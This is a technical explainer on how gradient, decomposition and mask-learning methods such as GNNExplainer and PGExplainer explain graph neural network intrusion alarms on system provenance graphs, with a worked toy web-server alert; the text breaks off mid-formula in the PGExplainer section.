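# Explaining graph neural network intrusion detectors on system provenance graphs: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX and their trade-offs

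## Provenance graphs, graph detectors and what there is to explain

A system provenance graph is a directed graph that records which programs, files and network connections on a computer acted on which others. Security researchers build these graphs from operating-system logs to detect intrusions, especially advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are slow, multi-stage break-ins by attackers who may stay inside a network for months and whose individual steps often look ordinary. Many recent detectors are graph neural networks (GNNs), neural networks that take a graph as input. A GNN can flag part of a provenance graph as an attack, but it outputs only a number, which does not identify the events behind it. Post-hoc explainers are methods for finding those events without changing the detector. The best known, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX, come from general machine-learning research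 and use no security knowledge. Any explanation they give on a provenance graph therefore needs two separate checks, whether its events really drove the detector's output and whether those events were the attack, because it can pass one and fail the other.

### From audit log to graph

A program must make a request to the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or send data over a network, and logging tools can record these requests. Windows and Linux each come with such a tool (ETW and Linux Audit), and researchers have written more detailed ones, such as CamFlow. *Kairos* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2023) turns the log directly into a graph. Each event becomes one directed, timestamped edge from the process that acted to the thing it acted on. The nodes are processes, files and network sockets (the endpoints of network connections). The nine kinds of edge represent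 a process starting, cloning or closing another process; opening, reading, writing or executing a file; and sending to or receiving from a socket.

Nodes also carry text, such as the path of a program or file, or the address and port of a connection. Neural networks need numbers, so detectors convert this text into vectors, for example with the word-embedding method Word2Vec. Then they split the graph into pieces, because a busy machine's graph can reach millions of nodes and edges. *PIDSMaker* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026), a common software framework for eight published detectors, splits it into 15-minute windows by default.

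The attack is usually a tiny part of the graph. In one exercise that Cheng and colleagues analyse, an attacker exploited a flaw in Firefox to enter a machine, planted a program called clean, ran it with full privileges, downloaded two more programs from a remote server and, a few days later, scanned the network. The graph has 690,000 nodes and 32.4 million edges. Cheng and colleagues trace about 3,119 log entries to the attack, or roughly one in ten thousand.

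That exercise was part of Transparent Computing, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The programme's recordings are the standard test data in this field. *DARPA Transparent Computing Program Data Release* (Keromytis, 2018) describes its third engagement, E3, held in April 2018. The plan was to run five recording systems (CADETS, ClearScope, FiveDirections, THEIA and TRACE) on separate machines. Scripts first generated ordinary activity; then a red team, which plays the attacker, carried out intrusions during weekday working hours while the ordinary activity continued. The red team's account of its own actions serves as the ground truth. According to PIDSMaker's *Datasets* page, the CADETS machine suffered three attacks, all through its nginx web server. OpTC (Operationally Transparent Cyber) is later and much larger, with 1,000 Windows 10 machines, 17.4 billion events and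 three days of red-team activity, including credential theft, data exfiltration and a malicious software update. Anjum, Iqbal and Hamelin (2021), in *Analyzing the Usefulness of the DARPA OpTC Dataset in Cyber Threat Detection*, count 292,367 malicious events in it, about 17 in every million. Keromytis warned that the E3 data was "practically guaranteed to be imperfect", and researchers have since labelled the attacks in several incompatible ways.

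### Message passing and pooling

A GNN gives every node a vector of numbers and then revises it, layer by layer, using the vectors of the node's neighbours. This is message passing. One common version is the graph convolutional network (GCN), whose layer Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write in a form equivalent to this:

h′(v) = ReLU( W · mean{ h(u) : u is v itself or a neighbour of v } )

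Here h(v) is the vector of node v before the layer and h′(v) is its vector afterwards. At the first layer, h(v) encodes the node's type and text. The layer averages the vectors of the node and its neighbours and multiplies the result by W, a matrix of learned weights. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula ignores edge type, so reading a file and writing to it have the same effect. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) describes a more general scheme in which each message can also depend on features of the edge.

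After k layers, a node's vector reflects everything within k steps of it. Suppose nginx has launched a command shell, bash, and bash has read the account file /etc/passwd. If messages travel both ways along edges, the vector for nginx contains some information about bash after one layer. After two layers it also contains some information about /etc/passwd, because the vector for bash already contained it after the first layer.

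To judge a whole graph, the detector pools the vectors of its n nodes into one, often by averaging them:

h(G) = (1/n) · Σ h(v), summed over all nodes v

A small final network turns h(G) into a probability of attack. *Cutting the Fuse* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the explainer ProvX, builds its detectors this way, with two message-passing layers, average pooling and a two-layer classifier. The detector raises an alarm when "attack" is the more probable of the two labels.

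This averaging matters for explanation because an alarm never depends on the malicious events alone. If a process touches one stolen file and 999 ordinary ones, the stolen file makes up about a thousandth of the average that reaches the process. Pooling dilutes a small attack in a large graph in the same way. Wu and colleagues note that benign background weakens the signal if the piece of graph is too large, while a piece that is too small may split the attack in two. Adding or removing benign nodes also shifts h(G), even when none of them is connected to the attack.

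### Alarms on graphs, nodes and events

Detectors raise alarms on graphs, nodes or edges. A graph-level detector gives one verdict on a whole graph or window. Unicorn, for instance, compresses an entire provenance graph into a single feature vector. Cheng and colleagues point out that in the Firefox attack, its alarm would leave an administrator with millions of edges to search. A node-level detector skips the pooling and derives a verdict from each node's final vector. ThreaTrace, a node-level detector, would flag processes such as Firefox and `clean`. This is a much better place to start, but the administrator would still have thousands of edges to trace. Event-level detectors, such as ShadeWatcher, score single edges. Kairos also starts from edges, scoring each by how badly a model of normal behaviour predicts it.

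A finer-grained alarm leaves less to locate. Even an alarm on a single node needs some explaining, because a two-layer GNN's output for that node depends on everything within two steps of it. Bilot and colleagues warn that coarse alarms can inflate detection scores while giving analysts less to act on, because correctly classifying a window counts as a success however many harmless events the window contains.

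Research on explaining these alarms has concentrated on fairly simple graph-level classifiers. Wu and colleagues cut the DARPA graphs into pieces with a community-finding algorithm, label a piece malicious if it contains at least one attack-related entity, and train three standard GNNs (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE) to tell the two kinds apart. *Interpreting GNN-based IDS Detections Using Provenance Graph Structural Features* (Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues, 2024), which presents an explainer called ProvExplainer, also uses GAT and GraphSAGE and leaves node- and event-level alarms to future work. Most intrusion detectors in the literature instead train only on benign activity and flag whatever they predict badly, so they have no "attack" class probability for an explainer to explain. Much of the evidence about explainers therefore comes from models unlike the detectors that security researchers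 propose to deploy.

The stand-ins also vary in quality. On OpTC, the GraphSAGE detector of Wu and colleagues classified 94% of the test pieces correctly, and about 7% of its alarms were false. Their GCN classified 74% correctly, and about 42% of its alarms were false. An explainer applied to a false alarm would be explaining the detector's mistake. The task may not even need such elaborate networks. Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, re-implemented eight leading provenance detectors and found that a simple neural network reached state-of-the-art detection on five of seven DARPA datasets.

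### What an explainer takes in and returns

A post-hoc explainer takes a trained detector with fixed weights and one alert graph, the part of the provenance graph that set off the alarm. It returns either a score for every edge or node, or a selected subgraph. Nobody can work through a ranking of several thousand edges, so the user sets a budget, K, and keeps only the K highest-scoring edges. Wu and colleagues keep 10 edges per alert on OpTC and 30 on E3.

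The explainer relies only on the detector's behaviour, not on the attack labels, so it produces a list of edges for a false alarm just as it does for a real one. Researchers use the labels later to check how much of the list was attack activity.

Explainers also need different degrees of access to the detector. Mukherjee and colleagues class GNNExplainer and PGExplainer as white-box methods because they use the detector's internals, such as its gradients. SubgraphX is a black-box method that needs only inputs and outputs. This matters to a company that has bought its detector from a vendor and cannot access the internals.

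*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) groups explanation methods into families by how they compute their scores, and three of these families recur throughout the security literature.

Gradient-based methods compute the derivative of the detector's score with respect to each input, such as an edge weight or a node feature. The derivative measures how much the score would change if that input changed very slightly, and the methods treat inputs with large derivatives as important. This takes little compute because it uses the same backward pass through the network as training.

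Decomposition-based methods distribute the model's output score backwards through the network. They assign each neuron in the last hidden layer the part of the score it contributed, then divide that part among the neurons of the previous layer, and so on back to the nodes, edges or paths of the input graph. The dividing rules aim to conserve the total, so that the shares assigned to the input add up to the output score.

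Perturbation-based methods change the input, run the detector again and compare the outputs. If removing an edge barely changes the output, that edge mattered little while the rest of the graph was in place. SubgraphX is one such method. It prunes nodes from the graph in a systematic search and evaluates the remaining subgraphs.

Yuan and colleagues also class GNNExplainer and PGExplainer as perturbation methods, although both use gradients. Both methods apply a mask to the graph, giving each edge a weight between 0 and 1, and run the detector on the masked graph to see whether its prediction stays the same. They then use gradients to decide what to adjust next. GNNExplainer adjusts the mask itself, while PGExplainer adjusts a small network that predicts masks. After many rounds, the user gets the resulting mask, whereas a gradient-based method reports the gradient at the original graph.

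The survey's fourth family is surrogate methods, which fit a simple, readable model to the detector's outputs and explain that model instead. ProvExplainer does this with decision trees. *GNN Explainers 2.0*, by Khan, Ke and colleagues, also classifies explanations as factual or counterfactual, regardless of the method that produced them. A factual explanation is a subgraph that is enough by itself to preserve the detector's output, while a counterfactual explanation is a subgraph whose removal reverses that output.

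### The web-server alert

It is hard to check whether an explainer is right about a real alert graph, because nobody knows exactly how the detector weighs each edge. The web-server alert, a small made-up case, avoids this problem because its scoring rule is fully known. In it, an attacker has exploited the web server nginx, as in the CADETS recordings, and used it to launch a shell. The shell reads the account file and contacts an address outside the network while the server continues its normal work.

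| Edge | Event | Part of the attack? | Score s if only this edge is missing | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | nginx executes bash | yes | −1 | 0.269 |
| e2 | bash reads /etc/passwd | yes | 3 | 0.953 |
| e3 | bash sends to an outside address | yes | 3 | 0.953 |
| e4 | nginx writes its access log | no | 2 | 0.881 |
| e5 | nginx reads index.html | no | 3 | 0.953 |

In place of a trained GNN, the detector is a formula. Let x1 be 1 when edge e1 is present and 0 when it is absent, and likewise for the other edges. The score is

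s = −2 + 4·x1·(x2 + x3 − x2·x3) + x4

The detector raises an alarm when s is above 0, and its probability of attack is sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With all five edges present, s = −2 + 4 + 1 = 3 and the probability is 0.953. The formula also accepts values of x between 0 and 1, which the gradient and mask methods require.

The expression in brackets equals 1 when at least one of e2 and e3 is present, and multiplying it by x1 makes it count only if nginx launched the shell. Because e2 and e3 are redundant, deleting just one of them leaves the score at 3, but deleting both lowers it to −1, which raises no alarm. A method that removes edges one at a time would therefore give no importance to e2 and e3, two of the three attack edges.

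Writing the access log (e4) is innocent, but it adds 1 to the score and raises the probability from 0.881 to 0.953. A trained detector could learn this association if, for example, busy web servers appeared more often in the malicious training graphs than in the benign ones. An explainer that gives e4 some weight describes the detector correctly, even if that doesn't help an analyst. Only e5 has no influence on the score.

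Even correct explanations of this alert can leave out much of the attack. Edges e1 and e2 are enough to keep the alarm on (s = 2), so they form a valid factual explanation, but it omits the outgoing connection. Removing e1 alone turns the alarm off, so e1 is a valid counterfactual explanation, but it omits both the file and the connection. Suppose the explainer returns three edges, the same number as in the attack. The attack edges e1, e2 and e3 score 2, while e1, e2 and the harmless log entry e4 score 3, the same as the full graph. If faithfulness means matching the full graph's score, the most faithful three-edge explanation includes a benign event and omits the outgoing connection.

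## Gradient and decomposition methods: Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and GNN-LRP

The simplest gradient-based explanation scores each edge by the derivative of the detector's score. On the web-server alert, with all five edges present, the derivatives are:

- ∂s/∂x1 = 4·(x2 + x3 − x2·x3) = 4
- ∂s/∂x2 = 4·x1·(1 − x3) = 0
- ∂s/∂x3 = 4·x1·(1 − x2) = 0
- ∂s/∂x4 = 1
- ∂s/∂x5 = 0

The launch of the shell (e1) ranks first and the harmless log entry (e4) ranks second. The other two attack edges, e2 and e3, both score zero, the same as the irrelevant edge e5.

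The zeros come from saturation. Because e2 and e3 are redundant, a small change to one has no effect while the other is present. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the problem with a network of the same form, whose output stops changing once the sum of its two inputs reaches 1. Real intrusions are likely to contain this kind of redundancy, since an attacker may read several sensitive files or contact the same server many times.

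The sigmoid saturates too. The derivative of the attack probability p is the derivative of s times p(1 − p). That factor is 0.045 at s = 3 and about 0.00005 at s = 10, so edges in a very high-confidence alert would get tiny scores. Their ranking within the alert would stay the same, but scores from different alerts would not be comparable. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT avoid this by explaining s instead of p.

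A derivative also describes the effect of a very small change, whereas an event either happened or did not. *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-grained Interpretations* (2021) warns that gradient-based explanations may therefore do poorly on discrete inputs such as a graph's connections.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed their method to show which regions of an image led a network to its answer. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted it to graphs by replacing image regions with nodes. It uses the node vectors of the last message-passing layer, where h_k(v) is the k-th number in the vector of node v:

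a_k = (1/n) · Σ ∂s/∂h_k(v), summed over all n nodes v

importance(v) = ReLU( Σ a_k · h_k(v) ), summed over all features k

The first line gives each feature a weight, which is the average effect on the score of raising that feature slightly. The second line computes the weighted sum of each node's features and replaces negative totals with zero. Suppose two features have weights 2 and −1. If the final vector of bash is (3, 1), its importance is 5. If the access log's vector is (1, 4), its total is −2 and its importance is 0. Because negative totals become zero, the user can't tell which nodes counted against an alarm.

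Average pooling simplifies the calculation. In a detector like those of Wu and colleagues, a node's final vector affects the detector's score only through the average h(G), so the gradient is the same at every node and the averaging in the first line has no effect. Two files with identical final vectors therefore get identical importance scores. If a single linear layer follows the pooling, the node totals before the ReLU add up exactly to the detector's score minus a constant. Wu and colleagues use a two-layer classifier, for which the totals are only a local approximation.

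Grad-CAM is also imprecise about location. Because of message passing, a high score for bash could come from bash itself, /etc/passwd or the outside address.

Pope and colleagues tested the method on molecules and on graphs of the objects in photographs. Its explanations for the two possible classes hardly overlapped, which is desirable, but together they marked 91% to 97% of the nodes. The researchers cautioned that this could be a problem on large graphs, and provenance graphs are much larger than the molecules they tested.

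### DeepLIFT and the reference input

DeepLIFT, the method Shrikumar and colleagues propose, deals with saturation by measuring a large change instead of a tiny one. The user chooses a reference input, a neutral case to compare the alert with, and runs the detector on both. If a neuron's activation is t on the alert and t⁰ on the reference, its difference is Δt = t − t⁰. DeepLIFT divides this difference among the neuron's inputs so that the contributions C add up to it:

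Σ C(x_i, t) = Δt

DeepLIFT divides each contribution by the change in its input to get a multiplier, m = C/Δx, which works like a derivative over a finite step. Multipliers combine across layers by the same chain rule as derivatives, so one backward pass is enough to compute them. For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. For a function of one input, such as ReLU, the basic "Rescale" rule uses the ratio of the change in output to the change in input.

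These rules need a network, and three lines reproduce the web-server formula for every combination of present and absent edges:

u = ReLU(1 − x2 − x3)

c = ReLU(x1 − u)

s = −2 + 4·c + x4

The reference is the empty graph, which has a score of −2. Adding e2 and e3 changes the input of u from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is ½. The input of c changes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is also ½. Multiplying back through the network gives e1 a contribution of 2 and e2, e3 and e4 a contribution of 1 each. The contributions sum to 5, which equals the rise in score from −2 to 3.

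| Edge | Gradient | DeepLIFT, compared with an empty graph | DeepLIFT, compared with ordinary server activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1: nginx executes bash | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| e2: bash reads /etc/passwd | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| e3: bash sends to an outside address | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| e4: nginx writes its access log | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| e5: nginx reads index.html | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The missing attack edges now have positive scores, but the log entry ties with them. The last column uses a reference in which the server writes its log and serves its page as usual, which has a score of −1. The log entry is the same in the alert and this reference, so it gets no credit, and the top three edges are the three attack edges. The detector is the same in both columns, and only the reference differs. Edge scores computed with the empty reference show why the alert scores higher than no activity, while those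 computed with the normal reference show why it scores higher than a normal server, which is closer to an analyst's question. However, the second explanation doesn't show that the detector also uses a benign cue.

The Rescale rule can still fail. Replacing the second line of the network with c = x1 − ReLU(x1 + u − 1) leaves the score unchanged for every combination of edges, but Rescale now gives all 4 points to e1 and none to e2 or e3, under the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0. Shrikumar and colleagues describe this failure for networks that compute the minimum of two inputs. Their second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately and averages the effect of each over the two orders in which they could be added. It gives 2 points to e1 and 1 each to e2 and e3 for both versions of the network.

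Choosing a reference is harder for a provenance graph than for an image. Shrikumar and colleagues use a black background for handwritten digits, and for DNA either the typical frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. A provenance graph has no equally obvious reference for "no event". Deleting every edge leaves /etc/passwd in the graph as an isolated node, whose vector still enters the pooled average. Setting all node features to zero keeps the edges but erases the information about the nodes they connect. Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery*, chose zero features as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, a related method that averages the gradient along a path from the reference to the actual input. However, a blank node may resemble nothing the detector saw in training, so its score may not be neutral.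 An average benign graph is hard to construct because graphs, unlike images, have no matching positions to average. Using several references is a partial solution. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes DeepSHAP, an extension that averages DeepLIFT scores over them.

Authors disagree about how to classify DeepLIFT. Shrikumar and colleagues place it among backpropagation methods, which include plain gradients. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) calls it decomposition-based. *Beyond Fidelity* (2024) describes it as a combination of Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, the decomposition method behind GNN-LRP. DeepLIFT resembles both groups because it divides up a total, as decomposition methods do, but calculates the shares with a chain rule, as gradient methods do.

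### GNN-LRP and walks

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the detector's score backwards through the network. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) extends LRP to GNNs as GNN-LRP, which scores walks instead of single nodes. A walk is a sequence of nodes that information travelled through, with one node for the input and one for each layer. In a two-layer detector, the walk /etc/passwd → bash → nginx means that information about the file reached bash in the first layer and nginx in the second. A walk can also stay at the same node for a layer, because each node includes its own vector in the average.

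For a graph convolutional network, the relevance that neuron k of node K passes back to neuron j of a neighbouring node J is

R(j) = R(k) · λ(J,K) · h_j · w′_jk / Z_k

Here λ(J,K) is the strength of the connection between the two nodes and h_j is the activation of neuron j. The adjusted weight w′ equals w + γ·max(0, w), where the setting γ favours positive contributions and makes the result less noisy. Z_k is the sum of λ·h·w′ over all neurons that feed k, so the shares add up to R(k). To score one walk, the method follows only the relevance that passes through the chosen node at each layer, summing over the neurons in that node.

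Walks help when events matter only in combination. Suppose e3 had never happened. The score would still be 3, which is 5 higher than for an empty graph, but the gradient would give 4 each to e1 and e2 and 1 to e4, for a total of 9. The total is too high because launching the shell and reading the file raise the score only together, and the gradient counts their joint effect twice. A higher-order method assigns 4 to the pair once.

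Conserving the total does not solve the saturation problem, however. With e3 restored, neuron u in the small network has zero activation, so the LRP rule passes it no relevance, and none reaches e2 or e3. The gradient scores for this alert add up to 5, the exact rise from the empty graph, yet two attack edges still get zero. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original LRP rules, without adjustments for numerical stability, are equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, which does not solve the problem.

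GNN-LRP does not always conserve even the total relevance. For the simplest version of the method, which uses only gradients, Schnake and colleagues prove exact conservation only for networks without constant terms (biases) in their neurons. They report that LRP conserves the total better when biases are negative. Their list of supported networks includes GCN, GIN and GraphSAGE with mean aggregation but not GAT, although Wu and colleagues apply GNN-LRP to a GAT. In a GAT, the strength of each connection depends on the node vectors, so the user also has to decide how to assign relevance to those strengths.

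Schnake and colleagues tested GNN-LRP by removing nodes from small artificial graphs, starting with those the explanation rated least important, and tracking how far the output moved. On a GCN, GNN-LRP scored 1.93, GNNExplainer 2.10 and random removal 3.39, where lower is better. This is evidence that the walks GNN-LRP identifies as relevant reflect what the network computes, at least on small graphs.

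### Busy nodes, pooling and edge scores

Hubs in provenance graphs, such as a web server that has touched thousands of files, distort relevance scores. For example, a hub might be connected to 1,000 files in a detector that uses average pooling and passes messages both ways. If all activations and weights are equal, pooling gives each of the 1,001 nodes about a thousandth of the relevance. One layer further back, each file passes half of its share to the hub, because that layer averaged the file's vector with the hub's. The hub ends up with about 50% of all relevance and each file with about 0.05%, whether or not any of the files was involved in an attack.

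Ganz and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GNNs that look for security flaws in source code. Several explainers placed most of the relevance on the root node of the code graph, to which everything else is attached. Removing the root nodes lowered the three detectors' accuracy by only 8%, 5% and 0%, so the explainers greatly exaggerated the importance of these nodes. Wu and colleagues likewise say that explainers that look for evidence supporting an alarm can pick out benign but highly connected background structures.

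Turning node scores into edge scores adds another source of error. Ganz and colleagues give an edge the harmonic mean of the scores of its two ends, 2ab/(a + b), which is high only if both are high. An edge between nodes scoring 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.18. If nginx both reads and writes the same file in a provenance graph, the two events get the same score, although only one of them may be malicious. The theft of a file by a busy process also gets a low score if the file's node has one. GNN-LRP loses less information because its walks follow edges, but a walk through two edges has one score, and the user must decide how to divide it between them. A plain GCN also merges repeated events between the same two nodes, and no explanation method can separate them afterwards.

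### Cost and access

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the detector and a partial backward pass. DeepLIFT needs a second forward pass, on the reference input, and a full backward pass. GNN-LRP in its basic form needs a forward and a backward pass for every walk, and the number of walks grows quickly with depth and with the number of neighbours. The web-server alert has five edges but 48 walks through a two-layer network if messages travel both ways. A hub with 1,000 neighbours has about a million two-layer walks and a billion four-layer walks.

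Schnake and colleagues suggest grouping nodes first and examining only the most relevant groups in detail, or abandoning a walk once its relevance is small. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) presents algorithms that find the most relevant walks in polynomial rather than exponential time, without listing every walk. The search is exact for walks between neurons but approximate for walks between nodes, which are the ones an analyst would want.

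All three methods need access to the detector's internals. Grad-CAM needs only the last layer's vectors and their gradients, while DeepLIFT and GNN-LRP need a suitable rule for each type of layer. He, Ji and Huang (2023) argue in *ILLUMINATI* that security analysts are better served by explainers that require no knowledge of the model.

### An earlier test on software vulnerabilities

Before researchers tried these methods on provenance alerts, Ganz and colleagues compared twelve explainers on three GNNs that find vulnerabilities in source code. Nine were general methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients but not DeepLIFT. The other three, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GNN-LRP (which they call Graph-LRP), were designed for graphs. Two of the GNNs were applied to C and C++ code from projects such as FFmpeg, QEMU and Chromium, and the third to Java code.

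The study used six criteria:

- **Descriptive accuracy:** how far the detector's accuracy falls when the highest-rated nodes are removed.
- **Robustness:** how many of the top nodes stay the same after random edges are dropped.
- **Contrastivity:** how much the types of highlighted nodes differ between vulnerable and safe code.
- **Sparsity:** how few nodes receive substantial relevance.
- **Stability:** how little the results vary over five runs.
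- **Efficiency:** how long an explanation takes.

No method did well on all three detectors. On ReVeal, one of the C and C++ detectors, Grad-CAM and GNN-LRP both scored 0.10 for descriptive accuracy, while randomly chosen nodes scored 0.18. Only CAM, the simpler method from which Grad-CAM developed, beat random choice, with 0.29. On the Java detector, Grad-CAM scored 0.33, ahead of GNNExplainer (0.29), GNN-LRP (0.23) and random choice (0.19). The third detector, Devign, was right only 56% of the time on data that was half vulnerable and half safe, so it had learned little that an explanation could reveal.

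Grad-CAM took about 0.1 seconds per graph, GNNExplainer 4 to 9 seconds and GNN-LRP 19 to 33 seconds. The slowest of these runs was on ReVeal, whose typical graph had only 333 nodes. GNN-LRP was this slow even with sampled walks, and the sampling made its results vary from run to run. It was also the least robust method on average, which the researchers attribute to its dependence on edges.

The general methods tended to be more faithful to the detectors, but they spread relevance over many nodes and favoured edges that only record the code's syntax. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer gave more weight to edges that show data and control flow, and Ganz and colleagues recommended these two for locating vulnerabilities. The study had no labels marking the correct nodes, so they based this recommendation on what an expert would expect to matter. They also raise the possibility that when a faithful explainer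 highlights meaningless edges, the detector may have learned the wrong thing.

Later studies of the same task also found disagreement. *Interpreters for GNN Based Vulnerability Detection Are We There Yet* (2023) tested GNN-LRP, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX, and describes such methods' explanations as highly inconsistent and unconvincing to security experts. Ganz, Rall and colleagues (2023), in *Hunting for Truth*, observe that competing methods highlight different regions of code. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the methods measure different things, as the three different sets of scores for the web-server alert show.

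Wu and colleagues used that first study's settings for the same six explainers instead of tuning them for provenance graphs. With those settings, on all three detectors, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and GNN-LRP found at least one attack edge in fewer OpTC alerts than GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX did.

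## Learned masks: GNNExplainer and PGExplainer

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer look for a smaller graph that still triggers the alert, rather than scoring edges on the full graph. Explanations of this kind are called factual. GNNExplainer fits a separate mask of edge weights to each alert, while PGExplainer trains one small network on many alerts and uses it to produce masks for new ones.

### From mutual information to a loss

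Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, define the best explanation as the small subgraph G_S that carries the most information about the detector's prediction Y:

maximise MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

MI is mutual information and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is zero when the detector gives one label a probability of 1, and highest when both labels are equally probable. H(Y) is constant because the detector's weights do not change, so only the second term matters. The best subgraph is the one that makes the prediction least uncertain when the detector receives only that subgraph.

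Minimizing entropy doesn't guarantee that a subgraph supports the detector's label, as the web-server alert shows. With no edges, the score is −2 and the probability of attack is 0.119, so the graph raises no alarm. With only e1 and e2, the score is 2 and the probability is 0.881, but the entropy is the same. For users who want to know why the detector chose a particular label, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with −log P(y | G_S), where y is the label of the full graph. This prediction loss is 0.127 for e1 and e2 and 2.127 for the empty graph.

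Finding the best subgraph by trying them all is hopeless, since 50 edges already have about 10¹⁵ subsets. GNNExplainer therefore treats each edge as an independent coin flip with its own probability m of staying in the graph. Averaging the loss over many random subgraphs would still be slow, so the method computes the loss once, on a single graph in which every edge has weight m. To keep the weights between 0 and 1, it adjusts an unrestricted number M for each edge and sets m = sigmoid(M). The full loss, in the form that most software uses, is

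L = −log P(y | masked graph) + a · Σ m + b · mean{ H(m) }

where H(m) = −m·log m − (1 − m)·log(1 − m). The second term penalises large explanations. The third is highest at m = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each edge towards being fully present or fully absent.

For each alert, GNNExplainer then works as follows:

1. Give every edge a random starting weight.
2. Run the detector on the masked graph and compute L.
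3. Compute the gradient of L with respect to every M, leaving the detector's own weights alone.
4. Adjust M slightly to lower L, and go back to step 2. Ying and colleagues repeat this 100 to 300 times.
5. Rank the edges by their final weights and keep the top K.

The gradient in step 3 is the same kind of derivative that failed on e2 and e3 in the full graph, but GNNExplainer computes it on many partly masked graphs, where e3 is weak enough for e2 to make a difference.

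### How strong the penalties are

PyTorch Geometric's source code for GNNExplainer sets the default coefficients to 0.005 for the size penalty and 1.0 for the entropy penalty, and the default number of epochs to 100. DIG, another graph learning library, sums the size penalty over all edges but averages the entropy penalty.

This difference matters on large graphs. Keeping an edge at full weight adds 0.005 to the size penalty in a graph of any size. Leaving it at half weight adds up to 0.14 to the entropy term in a graph of five edges, but only 0.0007 in a graph of 1,000 edges. The entropy penalty on each edge is therefore close to zero in a large alert graph, and many edges can end up with middling weights. The size penalty per edge stays the same, so the total grows with the number of edges. If all 1,000 edges have weight 0.5, it comes to 2.5, about 50 times the prediction loss of the full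 web-server alert. An attack whose evidence consists of many weak signals could lose most of its edges, because each edge reduces the prediction loss by less than it adds to the size penalty.

Ying and colleagues chose their GNNExplainer settings for graphs with fewer than 100 nodes. PyTorch Geometric advises users to adjust the size coefficient to the average number of edges per node, especially when that average is higher than in the original tests. This advice applies to provenance graphs, where some nodes have many edges. Wu and colleagues did not tune GNNExplainer for such graphs, so their results may understate what it can do.

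### GNNExplainer on the web-server alert

The table gives the loss for several possible explanations of the web-server alert. Every edge is either fully present or fully absent, so the entropy penalty is zero.

| Edges kept | Score s | Probability of attack | Prediction loss | Loss with size penalty (0.005 per edge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 2.127 |
| e1 and e2, or e1 and e3 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.137 |
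| e1, e2 and e3 (the whole attack) | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.142 |
| e1, e2 and e4, or e1, e3 and e4 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| All five | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.074 |

An explanation limited to two edges can pair the shell launch (e1) with either the file read (e2) or the outgoing connection (e3). Both pairs give the same loss, so the choice depends on the random initial mask values. The derivative of the score is 4·m1·(1 − m3) for e2 and 4·m1·(1 − m2) for e3. If m1 starts at 0.5, m2 at 0.6 and m3 at 0.4, the derivatives are 1.2 and 0.8. The edge that starts with the higher mask value has the larger derivative, so its lead tends to grow. One run may show an analyst the file read and the next may show the outgoing connection, with no sign that either explanation is incomplete.

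The three-edge explanation with the lowest loss includes the harmless log entry (e4). No positive size penalty makes the whole attack the best explanation, because the third attack edge always adds to the penalty and never raises the score. Dropping e4 lowers the loss only if the coefficient exceeds 0.078, about 16 times the default, and the best explanation then has two edges.

Cutting the ranking at K can cause another error. Suppose a run ends with weights of 1 for e1, 0.8 for e2 and e3, 0.9 for e4 and 0 for e5. The masked graph scores 2.74, close to the full graph's 3. But keeping only the top two edges leaves e1 and e4, which together score −1 and raise no alarm. GNNExplainer misses a better pair because it ranks edges individually. It split the evidence between e2 and e3, which are interchangeable, so the unique but less important e4 ranked above both.

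### PGExplainer: one network for many alerts

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, keep GNNExplainer's objective but no longer give each edge a free weight. Instead, a small neural network predicts the weight from the detector's own node vectors. For a graph-level alarm, the score of the edge between nodes i and j is

ω = MLP( [z_i ; z_j] )

Here z_i and z_j are the final vectors of the two nodes, and MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, a feed-forward network that takes the two vectors joined end to end. It has 64 hidden units in the original experiments. The probability of keeping the edge is θ = sigmoid(ω). For an alarm on a single node v, the MLP also receives z_v, because an edge that matters for one node's alarm may be irrelevant to another's.

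During training, PGExplainer should ideally keep or drop each edge at random with probability θ and check whether the alarm survives. A coin flip has no useful derivative, however, so the result would give no direction in which to adjust ω. Luo and colleagues use a smooth substitute, the binary concrete distribution:

e = sigmoid( (log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω) / τ )

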